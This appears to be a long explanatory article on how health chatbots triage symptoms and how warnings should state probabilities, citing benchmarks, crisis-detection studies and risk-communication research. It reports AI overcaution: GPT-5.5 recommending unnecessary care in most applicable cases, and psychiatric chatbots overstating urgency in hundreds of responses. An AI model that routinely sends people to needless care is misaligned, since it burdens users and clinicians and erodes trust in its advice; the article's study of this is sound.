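In 74 of the rounds, the models needed more information before they could give sound advice. They asked for it in only 19.0% of cases without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent doctor's visit straight away. A user who gets that advice may end the conversation without mentioning a detail that would have changed it, such as a weak arm or a new medicine.

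ChatGPT's reply to the dizzy user included questions but still failed this test. It gave three competing instructions: treat the dizziness yourself, call 911 if you have any of a dozen signs, and answer some questions. Hua and colleagues think the reply should have consisted of targeted questions and a few brief precautions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues are more sympathetic to conditional answers. In their test, 60% of free-text answers made their advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. They consider this a defensible way to start a conversation and compare it to what clinicians do.

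A conditional warning is more useful when the user can check the condition. "Go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250" helps a person with diabetes who has a meter. A list of a dozen signs leaves a frightened person to do the triage. But a chatbot that only asks questions doesn't protect someone who closes the app before answering. The safest opening is probably one or two danger signs that the person can recognize, followed by the most important question.

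Better questions would not prevent every error. On the public half of the test, models with the short instruction chose the right action in 58.4% of all rounds. In final rounds, when the patient had revealed everything, they chose it 73.9% of the time, so they were still wrong in about a quarter of those rounds.

The test may also be a little unfair to wordy models. Hua and colleagues limited each reply to about 225 words. This limit may have affected 14% of the replies given without the instruction, in some cases by cutting off a question near the end. The patients are more cooperative than real ones, since they reveal the relevant facts in the next round even if the model doesn't ask.

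More specific instructions may help. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then gave acceptable advice for 90.0% of the 60 vignettes, the highest score in their study. They tried this only once per model, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

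### Too much care or too little

The average scores in CARE-BENCH hide very different kinds of error. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro failed in nearly opposite ways:

| Error | GPT-5.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent case, but no urgent advice | 9.8% | 37.3% |
| No urgent need shown, but urgent advice | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| Professional care needed, but not recommended | 5.5% | 63.7% |
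| Professional care recommended unnecessarily | 56.9% | 14.6% |

The last row includes cases where the model should have asked a question before giving advice. Some of those patients would have needed a doctor, so the advice was premature but not always wrong.

GPT-5.5 seems to have a low threshold for recommending care, and Gemini Pro a high one. The wording of the instructions can change that threshold. Telling GPT-5.5 to be brief, safe and action-oriented cut the share of cases in which it failed to recommend needed care from 23.3% to 5.5%, but raised the share in which it recommended unnecessary care from 43.1% to 56.9%. A developer who adds such an instruction to make a chatbot safer may not realize how many more people it will send to the doctor unnecessarily.

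Thresholds explain only part of the difference between the models. With the same instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed needed care in 17.8% of cases and recommended unnecessary care in 35.0%. The sum of its two error rates was lower than either of the other models', so it was also better at distinguishing cases that needed care from those that didn't.

### If one question in 100 is urgent

About 19% of the CARE-BENCH rounds were urgent. At that rate, 56% of GPT-5.5's urgent warnings would be correct. Real users ask about vitamins, old test results and sore knees, so a much smaller share of their questions is probably urgent.

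Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of questions are urgent, or 100 in 10,000. GPT-5.5 would give urgent advice in 90 of those 100, but also in 16.5% of the other 9,900, or about 1,630. Only about 1 urgent warning in 19 would be correct. The warning multiplies the odds of an urgent problem by about 5.5, almost the same as an alert from Apple's hypertension feature.

At Gemini Pro's rates, about 1 in 10 urgent warnings would be correct, but it would miss 37 of the 100 urgent cases, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would therefore give about 38 extra false alarms for each extra urgent case it caught.

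These results depend heavily on the assumption that 1% of questions are urgent. If 5% were urgent, more than 1 in 5 of GPT-5.5's warnings would be correct. The false alarm rate in everyday use may also be lower than 16.5%, because the CARE-BENCH cases all describe a health problem, often vaguely. Everyday questions include ones about topics like vitamins, which are unlikely to prompt an urgent warning.

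### Psychiatric emergencies

A chatbot has to judge urgency from what the person writes, because no blood test shows that someone is about to harm themselves. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases in a study that first appeared in April 2026 and has since been revised. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 16%.

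The other 763 mistakes all overstated the urgency. The chatbots recognized 94% of emergencies but only 20% of cases that needed an assessment within a week, most of which they treated as more urgent. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health had done best on such intermediate cases. Psychiatric cases of intermediate urgency may be harder to judge, since the clinicians who rated them also agreed less often.

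Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, as expected if they differ mainly in their thresholds. They also ranked the cases in a similar order. The researchers created a rule for each chatbot to convert its answers to better-fitting urgency levels. This improved accuracy without missing more emergencies, so some of the over-triage may be avoidable without reducing safety. But the researchers tested the rules on reworded versions of the same cases, so the rules might work less well for new patients.

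When the chatbots missed an emergency, they had often detected that the person was getting much worse or could no longer stay safe, but gave this too little weight because the message mentioned no active suicidal intent or violence. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 misses, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a human would have caught none of them.

These results are probably better than a real conversation would produce. The typical message was 564 words long and contained every fact needed for the decision, whereas someone in a crisis may write a single line. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing chatbot, and a third is a contractor there. Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings.

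### A crisis banner that came and went

ChatGPT Health can show a banner saying "Help is available" with a link to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but in none when they added normal blood test results.

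They then expanded the test to 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and only four ever triggered the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, although having a method in mind is usually a sign of greater danger.

The forced choice of a letter probably doesn't explain this finding, because the banner is separate from the chatbot's answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the models directly, without ChatGPT's banner, so their replication didn't test it. ChatGPT can now draw on connected medical records, so normal thyroid results could end up alongside a message about suicide even if few people would type them in. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the test in January 2026, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since. In Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, the company says it updates the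 model continuously.

### Finding a few users among a billion

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI now claims more than a billion weekly users, so the number would be about 1.5 million if the share has stayed the same.

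Because so few users show these signs, a detector would need extremely high specificity to avoid flagging mostly the wrong people. Suppose it caught 90% of the 0.15% of users who show them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag nearly 10,000, so only about 12% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 740 of the other users. That would be hard, because a novelist, a nursing student or a worried parent may write much the same words as someone in danger.

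In a footnote, OpenAI also compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. The difficulty affects the 0.15% estimate too, because the company needs some kind of detector to produce it. If that detector wrongly flagged just 1 user in 1,000, and OpenAI did not correct for it, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be mistakes. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

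A helpline number takes a few seconds to read, so it makes sense to show it to many people who don't need it. Telling a user's family is much more serious, and a mistake could embarrass the user or put them in danger at home.

A chatbot can flag danger more reliably when it considers more of the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, so that ChatGPT can interpret a harmless-looking request in light of earlier distress. In the company's own tests of difficult cases, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The announcement does not include the starting rates or the share of ordinary users the system wrongly treats as in danger. OpenAI does report that users had no meaningful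 preference between everyday answers with and without the notes.

### Telling a friend or a parent

ChatGPT users can name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify if they seem to be in serious danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that a trained person reviews every notification before it is sent, usually aiming to do so within an hour. A second check like this can remove many false alarms, but it needs enough reviewers. If OpenAI had to review only 1% of the 1.2 million users in its 2025 estimate each week, it would have about 70 cases an hour, day and night. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

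Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also get safety notifications. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on a test of these alerts. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The chatbot also failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have.

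OpenAI disputes the result. It says alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too soon, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Reuters story. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that runs the institute, replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert.

The institute suspects that the alerts depend on weeks of history. If they do, the rule probably spares many parents a false alarm about a school essay or a dark joke. But parents would also get no alert if, on the first day of use, a teenager told the chatbot about a plan for suicide.

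## How should the chance be stated?

Health messages to the public usually leave out the chance. *PlainPairs* (2026), a study of US prescription medicine labels, found percentages in 91.5% of the side-effect sections for doctors, but in only 3.3% of the medication guides for patients. The guides usually list possible side effects without stating how often they occurred in trials.

A warning such as "you may have a heart condition" leaves out how likely that is. A maker with a trustworthy probability could express it as a word, a percentage, a count of people, a comparison or a picture. People can form very different ideas of the same chance depending on which of these the maker uses.

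The largest body of evidence comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a US project that reviewed 316 articles, published up to 2020, on ways of presenting health probabilities to the public. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025), by two of the project's researchers, concludes that no format is best for every purpose. One may help people compare two risks, and another may make them more likely to act. A warning already contains advice on what to do, so the main reason to add a number is to give people roughly the right idea of the chance.

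### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies state a risk as counts of people from a single group. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a version of the best-known example, which comes from the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage. Of 10,000 women who go for breast screening, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those 100 test positive. Another 950 women test positive among the 9,900 without cancer. A reader only has to add 80 and 950 to see that 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive, or 7.8%, have cancer. When the risk is given in percentages, as in the earlier mammogram example of base-rate neglect, the reader needs Bayes' rule.

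In 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind. The students reasoned correctly 46% of the time with natural frequencies and 16% of the time with percentages. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) tried to reconcile twenty years of such studies in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* Their analysis found lower success rates, 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. People were six times as likely to answer correctly with natural frequencies, but about three-quarters still got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many people converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder.

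Training can help people interpret probabilities, but a watch owner gets only a message. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes 160 gynecologists, of whom 21% could work out what a positive mammogram meant. After they learned to turn percentages into natural frequencies, 87% could.

People may also misunderstand a result without noticing. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted test results correctly when they were given as percentages, compared with almost 30% when they were given as natural frequencies. Yet people rated the two versions about equally useful. A maker that asks users only whether an explanation was helpful could easily choose one that almost nobody understands.

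All these experiments asked people to calculate the chance from other figures, but a maker can do that for them and state the result: "Of 100 people who get this warning, 5 have the condition." *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that a single chance like this seems equally likely to readers whether it is written as a percentage or a count out of 100. Much advice to "use natural frequencies" confuses reading a stated chance with calculating one. The full set of counts is still useful for explaining why most warnings from a fairly accurate watch are false, because it shows how many healthy people the watch checks.

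### "Rare", "unlikely" and "common"

European drug labels use standard words for how often side effects occur. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, compared the official meanings with readings by lay people and by four chatbots. The lay figures are averages from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a review of earlier studies:

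| Word | European label | Lay people | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 12% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 36% |
| Unlikely | Not used | 18% | 19% |
| Possible | Not used | 43% | 30% |

When a label says "rare", people assume the chance is at least 100 times higher than the label means. A few very high guesses may inflate the average, but other benchmarks are not much lower. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combined several studies and put "rare" at 7%.

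The choice between words and numbers affects decisions. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomized trials and found that people thought side effects were more likely when the risk was given in words than in numbers. Ancker and colleagues collected ten findings on intentions, and words had a stronger effect than numbers in eight of them. For example, people are less willing to take a drug when a side effect is described as "rare" than when it is said to occur in 0.1% of patients.

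Adding a number to a word such as "rare" helps people estimate the chance more accurately. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who read words and numbers together, and the gap was widest for low probabilities. It is less clear whether adding a word to a number helps, because the few studies that Ancker and colleagues found on this have conflicting results.

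### When a chatbot chooses the words

Chatbots often leave out numbers. When Jackson and colleagues asked four of them in March 2025 what words for likelihood meant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number in 31% of its answers and ChatGPT-4o gave none in 94%. The odds of an answer without a number were more than three times as high when the condition was severe, and more than four times as high when the user sounded anxious. A number might upset an anxious person, but without one they may imagine that the chance is higher than it is.

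More recent models still interpret probability words differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested how 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, turn these words into numbers. The models ranked the words correctly but generally gave them higher numbers than people do. They put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% for people. People's readings of "possible" tend to cluster near zero and near 50%, so it is a poor choice for a warning, whether a person or a model writes it.

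In a warning, the model has to turn a number into a word. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested this with nine models, most of them small. GPT-5.4 came close to expert scales, with an average error of about 8 percentage points, but all nine tended to overstate the likelihood. The lowest probability in the test was about 5%, so the results don't show how any of the models would describe a chance of 1 in 1,000.

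Longer explanations can also leave out important information. Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study*, had 300 people ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat about cancer screening. The researchers checked whether the answers included details such as numbers for benefits and harms. Without help, people got answers that earned 17% of the available points on one checklist and 13% on another. Reminding people to ask about the possible consequences of their options raised the scores moderately.

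The scores are low partly because the questions were short (a median of seven words) and often about screening in general. But even when the researchers wrote detailed questions themselves, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the points. Newer models may do better. A developer could also put the requirements in the chatbot's instructions, since a frightened user can't be expected to know what to ask for.

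### Absolute and relative risk

An absolute risk is the chance itself, such as 5 in 100. A relative risk compares it with another chance, as in "five times as likely". A relative risk can be accurate and still mislead people, because a tiny chance multiplied by five may still be tiny.

In 1995, British officials warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gigerenzer and colleagues later linked the scare to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

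Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker report that describing a risk factor's effect in relative terms changes people's intentions more than giving the absolute chances with and without it. But people do basic risk calculations more accurately with absolute chances. A company that measures success by how many users respond to a warning would therefore have a reason to use relative terms, the more misleading format.

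### "1 in X" and chances below 1%

"1 in 20" is the same chance as "5 in 100", but many people find it more worrying, perhaps because they can easily imagine being the one. Stefania Pighin and colleagues described this effect in 2011 using pairs such as "1 in 12" and "10 in 120". A 2014 study by Miroslav Sirota and colleagues confirmed the effect but found it smaller than the first results had suggested. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence as strong, with 16 of 22 findings showing the effect. There is also moderate evidence that "1 in X" makes people more inclined to act.

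The "1 in X" format also makes comparisons harder, because "1 in 100" is a smaller risk than "1 in 20" but has a bigger number. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, 2025) found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily when both risks have a denominator such as 100 or 1,000. A message that gives someone's chance before and after a warning should therefore use the same denominator for both.

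Many people have trouble with percentages below 1%. When Lisa Schwartz and colleagues (1997) asked American women to convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage, only about a fifth answered correctly. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) describes a large study in which people remembered whole-number percentages best and did worse with each added decimal place. In the same research, people trusted figures less when they had two or more decimals.

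For most readers, "1 of every 1,000 people" is probably clearer than "0.1%". But very large denominators can also mislead, because people tend to notice the number of victims more than the size of the group. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 of 100, though the second rate is almost twice as high. Later studies of denominators gave mixed results. A sensible rule is to use the smallest round denominator that gives whole numbers.

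### Comparing the chance with something else

Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that comparing the chance of illness with a familiar risk, such as a car accident, does not change how likely the illness seems. The evidence on adding the population's average risk is mixed, with about half of fifteen findings showing an effect.

The most useful comparison in a warning is probably with the person's own chance before the sensor reading, because it shows how much the reading changed that chance. If a young adult's chance of a condition rises from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, the reading is informative but the condition is still unlikely. Most of the research compares people with an average, which doesn't show this change.

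The message also has to say which people and what time period the number covers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "10%" alone. A watch owner who reads "5% chance of heart disease" can't tell whether that is the chance they have it now or the chance they will develop it by age 80.

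### Why small chances are hard to judge

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. In their 1992 model of how people choose between gambles, a 1% chance of a loss affects decisions about as much as a 4% chance would if people weighed probabilities exactly.

People often make the opposite error when they learn about a risk from experience. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people who sampled a gamble's outcomes instead of reading its odds tended to give rare outcomes too little weight. Someone may therefore overreact to a first warning of a 5% chance, then treat the same 5% as zero after several false alarms.

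When an outcome is frightening, people may barely respond to its probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. To avoid losing $20, the typical answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical answer was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. If people react to the word "cancer" as they did to the shock, telling a reader the chance is 1% rather than 5% may do little to calm them. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that anecdotes about people who suffered an outcome make it seem more likely, so a chatbot explaining a 5% risk should not illustrate it with someone who had the disease.

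People worry too little about some illnesses. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), patients often see a 20% chance of a broken bone as low or intermediate, although doctors consider it high.

### Pictures of people

An icon array shows the chance as a grid of small figures, such as 100 figures with 5 in a different color. Its design affects how large the chance seems. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance seems smaller in a full grid than as a number alone. If the picture shows only the 5 affected people, the chance seems larger. Adding a full grid to "5 in 100" doesn't change how likely or worrying the chance seems, but adding one to "1 in X" can reduce the exaggerated effect of that format.

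Grids seem to help most when people must understand several numbers at once or find numbers difficult. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people found icons easier to understand than written counts and were better at telling higher chances from lower ones. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes research in which grids helped patients with poor number skills more than other patients. A phone can display 100 figures clearly, but a watch can't, and 1,000 figures would be hard to read on either. A 2024 commentary, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found too little research to recommend animation.

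### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

The chance in a warning is an estimate. Suppose a maker follows up 300 people it warned and finds that 15 are ill. Its best estimate is 5 in 100, but the true figure could easily be from 3 to 8 in 100. The maker may worry that people will stop trusting it if it admits this uncertainty.

The best evidence on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust comes from outside medicine. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) showed 5,780 people facts about subjects such as unemployment, with and without uncertainty. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, and less than vague statements that the figure was uncertain. Ancker and colleagues identified only five findings on trust in health figures, too few to settle the question for medicine.

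Warning people about the AI itself can have a larger effect. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer or detailed cards about the risks of language models. The cards reduced trust in AI for health information by almost half a standard deviation, and by more when they were specifically about health. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. The loss of trust may be an improvement, because the people who understood the technology least had trusted it most. But the study did not measure whether people made better decisions.

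A plain range such as "between 3 and 8 of every 100" therefore seems safe to include where there is room. A chatbot should not replace the numbers with its own words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* found that even GPT-5.4 was poor at describing uncertainty, and that all the models defaulted to phrases like "somewhat certain" no matter how precise the estimate was.

### One warning in four wordings

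The second section described a detector with the accuracy of Apple's hypertension feature looking for a condition that 1% of people have. About 5% of its warnings would be true. Here is that result in four wordings:

| Format | Wording | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | You are unlikely to have this condition. | The chance is almost 1 in 5, or there is nothing to check. |
| Percentage | There is a 5% chance that you have this condition. | The watch is wrong 5% of the time, so the user is probably ill. |
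| Relative risk | You are five times as likely as average to have this condition. | The user is probably ill. |
| Natural frequencies | Of 1,000 people like you, 80 get this warning. Of those 80, 4 have the condition and 76 do not. | The user's chance is 4 in 1,000. |

On a European drug label, a 5% chance counts as "common", a word that lay people take to mean 59%. Two defensible words for the same chance could therefore leave readers with estimates of 18% and 59%.

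It is a guess that people would misread the percentage, but they make a similar mistake with mammograms. Another problem with the relative risk is that it depends on the comparison group. The warned person is five times as likely to be ill as the average person but about eight times as likely as someone who got no warning, and a maker could truthfully print either number.

Natural frequencies contain the most information but leave the reader to divide 4 by 80, and someone in a hurry may divide by the wrong total. A better message would give the result directly: "Of every 100 people like you who get this warning, about 5 have the condition and 95 do not. Before the warning, the chance was about 1 in 100." It gives both the 5 and the 95 because people think an illness is likelier when they read only the chance of having it than when they read only the chance of not having it. A link could lead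 to the full counts and an explanation of why most of these warnings are false.

A maker should still test this wording by asking people how many of 100 warned users have the condition. The prenatal study suggests that asking whether they like the message would reveal very little.

### Are numbers any use to most people?

A skeptic could argue that the maker should leave out the number and just say what to do. Many people can't convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage, and most get Bayesian problems wrong in any format. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) cites research in which neither numbers nor verbal labels had much effect on how people saw their risk. Ancker and colleagues found far better evidence that formats change perceptions than that they change behavior.

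Brian Zikmund-Fisher, who helped lead the reviews, makes a more moderate version of the argument in IHA's *Why Are You Giving Me This Number?*. He thinks a number should come with context and a purpose, and that patients often need to know only the level at which someone needs to act. For example, someone measuring their blood pressure at home mainly needs to know which reading means they should call a doctor.

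But people who get no number will still guess the chance. If they read "rare" as 10%, they may well take an official-looking warning to mean that they are probably ill. The poor results on Bayesian problems are also weak evidence against a message that gives the result of the calculation. And since people with the same chance can reasonably want different things, advising them without giving a number means making a choice that should be theirs.

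An urgent warning should leave out the probability, or at least put it where it can't delay a call for help. Someone with signs of a stroke needs to call an ambulance immediately, and reading that the chance of a stroke is only 10% could persuade them to wait.

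## What should a warning say besides the chance?

Someone who reads that they have a 5% chance of a heart condition still doesn't know whether to call a doctor tonight or next month. Chernoff's alert named the right arrhythmia, but he had to guess how urgent it was and spent a night in the hospital. A usable warning has six parts besides the chance:

| Part | Example for an irregular pulse | Main evidence that it helps |
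|---|---|---|
| What the system detected | Your pulse was irregular in five of six checks today. | Interviews and expert opinion |
| What it may mean | This can be a sign of atrial fibrillation. | Interviews and expert opinion |
| One next step | Ask your doctor for an electrocardiogram. | Randomized experiments |
| How soon to take it | Call this week. | Interviews and expert opinion |
| Symptoms that change the advice | Call an ambulance if you faint or have chest pain. | Interviews and expert opinion |
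| What the system can't detect | The watch can't detect a heart attack. | An experiment on test results |

The evidence is stronger for some parts of a warning than for others. Patients can tell an interviewer which details they valued, but only an experiment can show that a detail changed what people did. Some details have a practical use that is clear without an experiment. McGann, the emergency physician in Philadelphia, can do more with "150 beats per minute for ten minutes" than with "abnormal heart rate", so the warning should include the exact reading even if the wearer can't interpret it.

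### How doctors plan for being wrong

Family doctors often send people home without a firm diagnosis. To guard against mistakes, they use safety-netting, which means telling the patient what should happen next and when to come back. Roger Neighbour, a British family doctor, described it in 1987 as three questions for doctors to ask themselves: what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. For example, a doctor who thinks a cough is viral might tell the patient that it should clear up within three weeks, and to come back if it doesn't, or sooner if they cough up blood.

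Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, reviewed 95 documents on how doctors can give this advice well. Patients were more likely to follow the advice when the doctor explained the reasons for it, addressed their worries and gave clear time frames. Explicitly inviting patients back, even with the same symptom, also helped, because many feared the doctor would think they were wasting time. Such invitations matter because a vague symptom can take several visits to explain. *The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)* cites a study of 3,298 UK patients whose cancer was diagnosed as an emergency. Of these patients, 41% had seen a family doctor at least three times in the preceding weeks and months.

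Safety-netting is sensible, but few researchers have tested it rigorously. Only 2 of the 64 research articles in the review were randomized trials. Doctors also give this advice inconsistently. In *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care*, researchers watched videos of 77 consultations and found safety-netting advice in 26, limited advice in 33 and none in 18. A developer could make a chatbot more consistent by requiring it in every reply about symptoms, but the advice would still have to be right. All three models in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* sometimes gave incomplete lists of warning signs.

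Neighbour's second question is especially useful for warnings that are usually wrong. An alert about possible hypertension could say that a week of normal cuff readings would mean it was probably a false alarm, which would give people a way to stop worrying.

### Fear with nothing to do about it

A warning can frighten people into avoiding the problem. The communication researcher Kim Witte explained how in 1992 with the extended parallel process model, in which people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems large, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both try to control the danger, while the others try to control their fear, for instance by playing down the threat or refusing to think about it. Someone with no insurance who is told only to "see a cardiologist" might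 turn off the alerts.

Researchers have tested this idea many times, mostly with messages about subjects like smoking and vaccination. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could do it. Without that assurance, the effect was 0.21, still in the recommended direction.

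Other reviews are less favorable to fear. Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found the most defensive responses when a strong threat came with little assurance. Peters, Ruiter and Kok's *Threatening communication* (2013) found that threats changed behavior only when people had high confidence in the action. It covered only six studies, because it was limited to experiments that varied both the threat and the assurance and measured behavior. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but much of it concerned attitudes and intentions, and people who intend to see a doctor don't always go.

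*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) used 158 group comparisons to examine whether it helps to tell people that the recommended action works or that they are able to do it. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they said the action works and 0.18 when they didn't mention this. Encouragement such as "you can do it" made no measurable difference, though only one study had tested it separately.

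Making it easier to act on a warning may do more than urging people to act. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students frightening information about tetanus and urged them to get a shot. Some students also got a map showing the health center, a list of times when shots were available, and a request to plan their visit. In this small study, 8 of the 29 students who got the extra help had the shot, compared with 1 of the 30 who didn't. A watch alert could offer similar help with a button that calls the doctor's office, or a list of free clinics for people who have no doctor.

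Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, which suggests that makers have little reason to use alarming language. Messages had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action instead of a repeated one. If that holds for watches, more people will make one phone call than take a week of cuff readings. But this result comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

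These experiments are an imperfect guide to health alerts. About half of the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were people aged 18 to 22, and most of the messages described a general danger, which is less personal than an alert about the reader's own heart. Evidence on behavior is also scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behavior. In that one, fear made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

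The assurance must also be true. A maker can promise that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes. It can't yet promise the same about treating atrial fibrillation that a watch finds in someone without symptoms, but it can say that an electrocardiogram may show whether the alert was right.

### What 1,298 people did with a chatbot's advice

Good advice can still fail if the user leaves out an important fact or misses the right part of the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

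Participants read up to two of ten invented scenarios each. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had led to their choice. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, and to a language model that played the part of a patient consulting them:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
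|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Communication between people and the chatbots failed in both directions. Alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation with people they mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time, apparently because they hadn't received all the facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with a message that lacked necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. This happened to the participant who left out "the worst headache I've ever had".

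Even more information was lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A chatbot that lists several possibilities leaves the user with the hard task of choosing among them, which most users are poorly equipped to do. This is a good reason to give one clear next step, even when the diagnosis is uncertain.

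Some errors were the chatbots' own. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and also Australia's emergency number.

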